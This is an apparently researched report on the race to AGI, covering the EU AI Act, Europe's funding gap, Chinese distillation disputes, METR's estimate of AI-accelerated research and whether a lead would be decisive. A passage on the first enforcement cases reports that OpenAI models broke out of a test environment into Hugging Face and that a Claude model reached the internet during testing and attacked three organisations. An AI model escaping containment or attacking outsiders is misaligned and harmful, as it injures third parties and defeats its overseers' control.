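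A war over Taiwan would be worse for both sides. A 2024 Bloomberg Economics analysis, published in The Columbian as *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, assumes that a war would also cut off chips from China, Japan and South Korea. Huawei could not then count on growing while its rivals stalled. Bloomberg's newer estimate, reported in Insurance Journal (2026), is that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output.

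Less extreme disruptions might mainly raise prices. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy institute, cites a government working paper that found a major disruption of trade with Taiwan would make logic chips 59% more expensive in the United States. The richest AI companies could pay that, but smaller developers would struggle, including Mistral and most others in Europe, which would bid against American companies for whatever Nvidia could still deliver. Europe's car industry would also suffer. Bloomberg's 2024 analysis put the loss for industries that use older chips, such as cars and home electronics, at 35% in a blockade and 62% in a war.

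## Does EU regulation keep Europe out of contention?

EU regulation probably slows the use of AI in Europe, but it explains little of why no European company is at the frontier. European developers have much less money and computing power than American ones, and this was true before the EU had any rules for AI models. The AI Act, the law critics blame most often, also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

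### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including any frontier model that a company offers in the EU.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, images or video. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of full speed could do that much training in about a month. The company that puts the model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that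 build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary.

A company that adapts someone else's model takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most European start-ups build on other companies' models using far less computing power than that, so this part of the Act doesn't apply to them.

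The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about a month's work for 10,000 H100s. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Unless it persuades the Commission that the model is less capable than the threshold implies, it must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. Kimi K3's main training run probably used more than twice the threshold, and GPT-6 Astra used about 94 times as much.

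The Act does not require developers to get a licence before training a model, and it sets no limit on how capable a model may be. Developers can meet the extra duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign it.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover, although the law requires fines to be proportionate.

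The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending law postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies from then on | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful uses | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Same |
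| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of AI systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 |
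| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), helps the Act's critics by admitting that the compliance burden had been "heavier than expected" because technical standards for high-risk systems were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check them. Companies would therefore have had to comply before they knew exactly how.

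### The first enforcement cases

The Commission's first known inquiries under these rules concern two American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

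On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could start in December or be delayed until January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a possible defence because both incidents happened during testing. The Act exempts models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. But *Article 55* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale. The Commission could therefore argue that a company with models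 on sale in Europe must also control the dangers of its internal research.

This dispute matters for AGI because a company would probably have AGI in its own laboratory before it had a product to sell. If the research exemption is broad, the AI Office might have no power over the system until the company offered it to Europeans, after someone had already reached AGI first. The Commission does treat internal use of a model as putting it on the market when the company needs that use to provide a service to others. Nobody has tested whether this covers an AI that does its developer's research.

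### The case that regulation holds Europe back

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case that regulation holds Europe back in a 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks (quoted in Tech Policy Press). He objected to laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm, such as the AI Act's computing threshold. He thought that only larger companies, which were often not European, could cope with the burden (Legal Dive). In September 2025 he called the Act "a source of uncertainty" (Kroet and Genovese 2025).

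Many European companies agree with him. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Roucher's *Draghi report* reproduces part of an earlier open letter, organised by Meta, that called European decisions "fragmented and unpredictable". The letter complained mainly that data protection authorities had left companies unsure which data they could use to train AI.

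Companies have also launched products late in Europe, or not at all. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the United States. Meta's licence for some Llama models that can interpret images excludes companies and individuals based in the EU.

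The best evidence that European rules can reduce innovation comes from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Economists compared European and American companies before and after that date to cancel out changes that affected both groups. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the number of venture capital deals for European technology start-ups fell by about a quarter relative to American ones. Using records from a large cloud company, Demirer and colleagues found that European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms. They estimated that the law was equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the arrival of new ones fell by half.

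Estimates of the AI Act's cost are much less reliable. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, estimated the cost at €31 billion over five years. It used figures from researchers at CEPS, a Brussels institute, who replied that it had treated the highest possible cost as typical. The figures also concerned high-risk systems rather than frontier models.

Critics can accept that the AI Act applies to everyone and still argue that it hurts European companies more. An American start-up can grow and make its mistakes at home, then hire European lawyers once it is rich. A European start-up usually sells to its neighbours first, so it has to comply from the beginning. Much of the cost is also the same for small and large companies, since both must write the same kinds of documents.

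### Does the timing fit?

The AI Act cannot have caused the delayed launches of 2023 and 2024, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Bard was delayed over the GDPR, and Apple blamed its delays on the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. Draghi may be right that Europe has too many technology laws, but repealing the AI Act would not have brought these products to Europe sooner.

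A late launch also harms European users more than European developers. While Europeans waited for Bard, Google could keep improving it, and any European company selling a chatbot had one fewer competitor.

The gap with the United States is older than the Act. According to Draghi's own report, about 70% of the most important AI models since 2017 came from the United States. Investors could have reacted to the Act before it applied, once the Commission proposed it in April 2021, but not in 2017.

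Mistral's record gives the critics a better argument. Its lag behind the frontier roughly quadrupled between July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force, and April 2026. But about a third of that increase came before Mistral had any duties as a developer of general-purpose models, and the same duties applied to its American and Chinese competitors from the same day. Investors who knew about the Act still put €1.7 billion into Mistral in September 2025, a month after the duties began, with €1.3 billion of it coming from ASML.

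The size of the compliance costs also makes the Act an unlikely explanation. If a developer needed 50 people to handle the extra duties, at €200,000 each, it would spend €10 million a year, or 0.6% of what Mistral raised in that round. That would be a serious expense for a company whose model barely crosses the threshold, since the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. But a company trying to match GPT-6 Astra would spend far more on chips.

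Compliance could delay a release as well as cost money, and a delay of a few weeks matters when rivals publish new models every month. However, most leading developers already tested their models for dangerous abilities before the Act required it.

Gilad Abiri goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that good rules often speed up innovation, because clear duties reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. But emissions limits give carmakers a reason to invent better engines, while having to document training data gives AI developers no similar reason to invent better models. The research therefore gives more support to the view that regulation need not do much damage than to the view that the AI Act helps.

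### Countries outside the AI Act

Similar countries without a law like the AI Act are not ahead of the EU, which suggests that the Act is not what keeps Europe from the frontier. Britain, Switzerland, Canada and Japan have no such law, and all have good universities and rich investors, but Artificial Analysis ranked the French model Mistral Large 4 above all their models.

Google DeepMind, Britain's strongest AI laboratory, shows what a European team can do with American money. Google bought it while Britain was still in the EU and before the GDPR applied. Since leaving the EU, Britain has been able to write its own AI rules, but it has not produced another developer of frontier general-purpose models.

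Switzerland has many AI researchers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in Zurich. The best-known Swiss language model is Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter per token, less than one-hundredth of what Astra needed. The Swiss team designed Apertus to comply with EU rules, although Switzerland is outside the EU.

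This comparison has weaknesses. Britain and Switzerland have privacy laws much like the GDPR, so comparing them with the EU reveals little about that law's effects. Their companies must also follow the AI Act if they sell models in the EU, because the Act applies regardless of where a company is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). And both countries are much smaller than the EU.

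China is harder for the critics to explain. Since August 2023, its government has required companies to submit chatbots for a security assessment and register them before offering them to the public. That is stricter than anything the AI Act requires before a release, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier.

### Money, markets, power and people

The shortage of capital explains more of Europe's position than regulation does. American companies received 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%, according to Draghi's report, as cited by ANSA (2024). If the GDPR had permanently cut both the number of European deals and their total funding by a quarter, reversing that cut would raise Europe's share from 6% to about 8%, still less than a seventh of the American share.

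The German company Aleph Alpha was once Europe's main hope for a rival to OpenAI, but in 2024 it turned from building its own large language models to helping businesses and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that simply having a European model was not enough of a business. At the time, the AI Act's requirements for such models were still almost a year from taking effect.

European start-ups also struggle to grow because the single market is still fragmented. A company that expands from France into Germany and Poland meets different languages, tax systems, employment laws and public buyers. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries act like a tariff of about 110% on services. Investors expect these barriers to slow a European company's growth, so they offer it less money than an American one.

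Part of this fragmentation is regulatory, so the explanations overlap. According to Lawfare, Draghi's argument includes the costly procedures that inventors face across different national systems. He also complains that the GDPR and the AI Act overlap in unclear ways (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). But fragmentation is partly an argument for more EU law, because without the AI Act, member states could have passed up to 27 separate laws. American companies fear a similar mix of state laws in the US.

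Energy is a real but smaller handicap for developers. European electricity can cost two to three times as much as American, according to Fortune (2026). A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If American power costs $70 per megawatt-hour and European power two and a half times as much, the European operator pays about $92 million more a year. Building and equipping the site might cost $4 billion, mostly for chips that last about five years, or $800 million a year. The more expensive electricity would add a little over a tenth to that annual cost. Slow grid connections may do more harm, because developers cannot train models on chips they have no power to run. Operators can avoid some of the expense by building in France or the Nordic countries, where power is cheaper.

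Emigration is harder to separate from the shortage of capital. Draghi's report found that close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 and later worth over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Researchers leave for similar reasons, since American companies pay more and have more chips. But some return or stay. Mistral's three founders had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta, and they started the company in Paris in April 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

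Mistral would still have to raise tens of billions of euros for chips even if the EU abolished all its technology laws. With that money, it could probably train a competitive model and comply with the laws as they stand. The GDPR studies deserve to be taken seriously because regulation could be one reason the money is so hard to raise, though it is unlikely to be the main one.

### Using AI and building it

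Regulation probably has a larger effect on how quickly European organisations adopt AI. A hospital or bank that wants to use a model for a high-risk purpose may face the AI Act, the GDPR and the rules of its own industry at once, with no specialist staff to deal with them. Draghi focused on this problem in 2025. *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he wanted to pause the high-risk rules and warned that legal uncertainty was slowing the deployment of AI. He did not ask for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models. The EU then did much of what he wanted by postponing the high-risk rules in the Omnibus.

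Regulation cannot fully explain even how widely businesses use AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, although the same EU laws apply in both. Differences in skills, wealth and company size must account for much of that gap. The high-risk rules also did not yet apply in 2025, though some businesses may have held back because they knew the rules were coming.

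Slow adoption could eventually affect who builds frontier models. Mistral sells mainly to European businesses and governments, so when they delay adopting AI, it has less revenue to spend on chips. But its American competitors lose European sales too, and some European customers are more willing to buy from a European supplier because they worry about depending on the United States.

### Influence without a frontier model

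Europe can affect how foreign companies build AI because its market is too valuable for most of them to give up. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Companies often find it easier to run one set of safety tests for the whole world than a separate set for Europe, so EU rules can change how they test AI outside Europe too.

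The AI Act gives the EU much less power over who reaches AGI first than over which models are sold in Europe. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, the company would lose its European sales but keep its chips, its researchers and the model itself. OpenAI could also decide that AGI was worth more than the European market and launch it elsewhere. The rules would slow a leading developer only if it changed how it trained or tested its models everywhere. Every competitor with customers in the EU would have to make similar changes, but a Chinese company that sold only at home would not.

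ASML gives Europe a much stronger hold over the race, since factories need its EUV machines to make the most advanced AI chips. If the Netherlands stopped supplying and servicing the machines, chip production would suffer everywhere, though existing machines would keep working for a while. The Dutch would have strong reasons not to do this. ASML makes the machines' light sources in California, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off this essential part, and Europe buys its own AI chips from the factories that would suffer. The decision belongs to the Dutch government, not the European Commission.

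The Netherlands has used its power over export licences in line with American policy, keeping ASML's best chipmaking machines out of China. This has limited how many advanced chips China can make, while the AI Act places the same duties on every developer that sells in Europe. Europe has therefore probably had more effect on who reaches AGI first by restricting ASML's sales than by regulating AI.

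## Does a lead last, or do followers catch up?

Since 2023, Chinese developers have matched American models within months of their release, but they have never taken the overall lead. The gap has stayed small because knowledge spreads quickly from the leading companies to their rivals. AI has now begun to speed up AI research, and the gap could grow if this helps the leaders more than the followers. There are years of evidence that knowledge spreads, but most of the evidence about AI-assisted research dates from the past few months, and companies keep much of it secret.

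### How knowledge reaches followers

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, without explaining how it was trained, but four months later DeepSeek's R1 slightly beat o1 on several tests. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that R1 scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on a mathematics competition, and 49.2% to 48.9% on a software engineering test. The release of o1 had helped OpenAI's rivals by showing them that training a model to reason at length would work. DeepSeek then published its method, which made it easier for others to follow.

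Developers who release open-weight models give away the finished model. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, so the four-month estimate is probably too low.

Open weights do little to help China catch up, because most of the best open models are already Chinese. Open weights help other countries more. A European company that can't afford a frontier training run can start from a Chinese model that is much better than anything Europe has built. But downloading a model does not give the company the chips or the experience to train the next one.

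Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Someone who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any files. California, home to most of the leading American developers, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Some researchers go to China, such as Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025.

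In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Stealing a model's weights would help a rival much more than stealing documents. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so they would fit on an ordinary hard drive. A rival that stole the leader's best model would catch up at once, but would still have to work out how to build a better one.

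### What distillation can copy

Distillation works because finding a good answer takes far more computing power than learning from one. A model that learns by trial and error may need hundreds of attempts to solve a hard problem. If a stronger model (the teacher) has already solved it, a developer can train a weaker model (the student) on the written solution. The developer sends the teacher a very large number of questions, throws away the bad answers and trains the student to predict the good ones. The student learns patterns, such as how to plan a program or check a calculation, that also work on new problems.

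A student model can learn only from answers that the teacher model's owner allows it to give. American companies often show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and they block answers on dangerous subjects. The Decoder suggests that this blocking may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general tasks. K3 scored 32% on the test of browser flaws, compared with 76% for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters stop Claude from answering advanced questions about cyberattacks, so training data made from Claude's answers would contain few answers to such questions.

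That can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was also well behind American models on CAISI's long software tasks, and companies don't block ordinary programming. A better test would compare Chinese and American models in other blocked subjects, such as parts of biology. If distillation explains the pattern, Chinese models should be unusually weak there too.

In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compares distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. A student model is also unlikely to surpass its teacher by imitation alone, although its developer can train it further by trial and error. Outsiders also can't start distilling a model until they have access to it.

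### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. One allegation involved more than 24,000 fake accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). In April 2026, the day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House science office accused mainly Chinese organisations of distilling models on an industrial scale. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

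The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could impose sanctions, and President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying", as DW reports.

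Some distillation almost certainly took place, since developers everywhere use the technique, but it is harder to tell how much it helped. Outsiders can't check the companies' records of who used their models, and the companies have a commercial reason to blame copying for a rival's success. If each of those 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the tokens used to train the Swiss model Apertus. So distillation can improve a strong model in the later stages of training, but it cannot replace the initial stage. Moonshot also released K3 only five weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, which left little time to use Fable 5's answers.

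Chris McGuire, writing for CFR, thinks distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions of dollars in research costs, perhaps billions. Neaher mostly credits Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources for K3. McGuire also accepts that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with American ones in making their algorithms more efficient, which they couldn't do just by copying answers.

Jessica Brandt, also of CFR, suggests barring companies that do this from dollar transactions and adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. She also wants other countries to treat distillation as industrial espionage. These measures would make distillation riskier but would not affect published research or staff movement. If the United States stopped distillation, observers could judge from the next Chinese models how much it had mattered.

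### AI that speeds up AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were already an integral part of research at the leading AI companies by January 2026. Chief scientists from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI later signed a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" (reproduced by Clark).

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were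 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR based its estimate largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year. But AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

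Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently expects its methods to be useful to rivals if they become public.

Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) estimated the difference with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and AI multiplies the amount of code they produce by M, their overall output is multiplied by M<sup>β</sup>. If they spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their output is multiplied by 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. The figure drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up less important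 code, and would be lower still if the new code is just longer. More productive researchers must also still wait for chips to run their experiments.

Google's experience supports this caution. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. AI did most of the work on 91% of code changes in September, up from 44% in April, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

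In an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more excited, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). AI may have begun to help more since October, or he may have meant that it helps with individual tasks without speeding up the overall pace. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the October finding may already be out of date.

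If Anthropic is speeding up and Google is not, Anthropic will pull away from its American rivals as well as from China. Americans could call this a national lead, even though only one company would have it.

### How a faster leader changes the gap

If a follower is eight months behind and both developers improve at the same speed, the follower will still be eight months behind a year later.

Suppose the leader starts 8 months ahead and doubles its pace, while the follower's pace stays the same. Over the next year, the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from 8 months to 20. The follower would then need 20 months at its own pace to reach the leader's level at that point. On Epoch's index, where the old pace is 14 points a year, the gap would grow from about 9 points to 23.

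The capability lag in months would grow much more slowly. Two months after it sped up, the leader passed level 12, where the follower is now. That was ten months ago, so the lag has grown only from eight months to ten.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap in capability | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 months |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 months |
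| 8 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 8 months |
| 12 | 32 | 12 | 20 | 10 months |
| 24 | 56 | 24 | 32 | 16 months |

After the leader speeds up, the measured lag does not change for the first eight months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached earlier. If American progress began to accelerate in October 2025, when METR's data show a change at Anthropic, China's lag would have started to grow only around the middle of 2026. The steady lag before then is therefore not evidence against an acceleration. If the new pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which is METR's plausible range, the lag after a year would be 9 to 11 months, but the gap in capability would equal 12 to 32 months of progress at the old pace.

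### Can followers speed up too?

The example assumes that the follower never learns to work faster. But when reasoning models sped up progress on three of the four measures that Epoch AI studied, Chinese developers soon learned to build them too and stayed about seven months behind.

If the follower in the example also doubled its pace eight months after the leader did, it would stay eight months behind. The gap in capability would grow from 8 to 16 and then stop. For the first eight months, this outcome would look the same as the one in the table, where the gap keeps growing.

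Chinese developers can already use AI, including their own open models, for research. But AI that does research needs chips to run on and chips for its experiments. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it admitted that it had too few chips to offer the model to most customers. A Chinese laboratory with a model as good as Anthropic's could therefore run fewer copies of it than Anthropic could. McGuire thought in April that the American lead might already be growing, because American companies were using AI to develop their next models.

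### Unreleased models

Published comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. Suppose an American company uses a new model for three months before selling it, while a Chinese company releases its own after one month. A comparison of public models would make the American lead look two months shorter than it is. If the Chinese company waited longer than the American one, the comparison would exaggerate the American lead.

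The date of a single announcement can also change the measured gap. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the model as more than eight months' progress in two months, and notes that Anthropic could easily have announced it earlier or later. If Anthropic had waited until the summer, China would have seemed closer that spring without having made any more progress.

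Keeping a model private also makes it harder to copy, because rivals can't distil it without access, while its owner can still use it to help develop the next one. If the leading companies kept their best models to themselves, the gap between public models could stay small while the real gap grew. Competition between American companies discourages this, because a company that holds back its best model may lose customers to another American company. The models released as a result give Chinese developers more to learn from.

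### Following and overtaking

A developer that stays six months behind until someone reaches AGI will come second. Catching up also gets harder as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. To overtake the leader, a follower needs better ideas or more resources, unless the leader slows down.

American companies often overtake one another. On Epoch AI's index, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. The differences were within the margin of error. When developers are this close, the order can depend on who releases a model first. A Chinese company whose lag fell to a few weeks, as happened on one index in July, could come first in the same way.

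The 2025 State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard. The lead must be on a broad ranking and survive routine updates, so Kimi K3's first place in web design would not qualify. When the report's page on the prediction was last updated, Chinese models had reached Arena's top five but had not held first place, and the page estimated that they were about one release cycle away from it. That estimate now looks optimistic about China, since China's best model had fallen to twelfth on Artificial Analysis's index by early December.

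Other forecasts depend on what governments and investors do. McGuire believes the United States could get years ahead if it closed the gaps in its controls on chips, chipmaking tools and models. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW in July that he expected an American AI bubble to burst within three to 12 months. If it did, American companies would have less money for chips, and Chinese developers could catch up without speeding up.

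Prediction markets are less useful here. Polymarket, for example, has offered bets on which company will top Arena's ranking at the end of a month. Arena measures which answers people prefer, so even a perfect forecast of its ranking would be little help in predicting which country will reach AGI first.

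## Would being first be decisive?

A country that reached AGI a few months before its rivals probably could not dominate those with nuclear weapons, though it could gain a lot of power over everyone else. How much it gained would depend on how fast AI kept improving and whether the new AI could disarm a nuclear power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant an advantage that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner applies the idea to nations in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

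1. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. According to Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he noted that leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead. If AI improves at an accelerating rate, a project that starts slightly later could still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence brings military and economic dominance. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing weapons day and night, and an economy growing by tens of percent a year.
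3. The leader can stop others from following. Bostrom's leader could form a "singleton", a single authority able to solve the world's major coordination problems. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to use their lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

### How months could become decades

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks the coalition won because its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. He also thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because a century of military progress might take less than a decade with superintelligence.

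If technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a lead of a few months would not be decisive, because six months would bring only five years of ordinary progress.

| Speed of technological progress | What a six-month lead is worth | Lead needed for a 20-year advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the usual speed | 1 year | 10 years |
| Ten times | 5 years | 2 years |
| Forty times | 20 years | 6 months |

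Aschenbrenner accepts this for most scenarios. He thinks "mere months" could be decisive only if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, which is far less than a fortyfold speed-up, and the estimate concerns AI models rather than weapons.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed an objection to Grace's summary. He argued that small groups with a new technology usually lose their lead because the rest of the world does more research. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

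His objection is weaker when applied to a country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if its economy tripled while the others didn't grow, it would be as large as all of them combined. But even at 30% growth a year, tripling would take about four years, and in six months the economy would grow by only 14%.

New weapons also take time to build. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it and armed forces practised in using it. Armies can be slow to adopt software too. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for secret work. He cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a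 20-month-old version of Claude. At that pace, a rival could close a six-month gap before the leader's armed forces had used the better model.

Hacking is the main exception, because an AI that finds security flaws can exploit them without waiting for a factory to build anything. Chinese models are also furthest behind in this area. Fearon accepts that if only one side could break into the other's military networks, it would have a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. Graylin replies that such leads are brief, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in hacking tests. But both companies are American, so this example does not show that China would catch up as quickly.

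### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for reaching AGI first is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That four-year lead was much longer than any lead in AI today.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States advantages. The country dropped two bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days of the second. It could then send most of its soldiers home and still promise to protect Western Europe from a much larger Soviet army. It also had a strong position in talks about who should control the new technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals from 1944 to 1946, including the American Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority.

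But the United States could not make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan, leave Eastern Europe or stop working on a bomb. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The Americans and British flew in food and coal. Meanwhile, spies inside the American bomb programme were helping Soviet scientists catch up.

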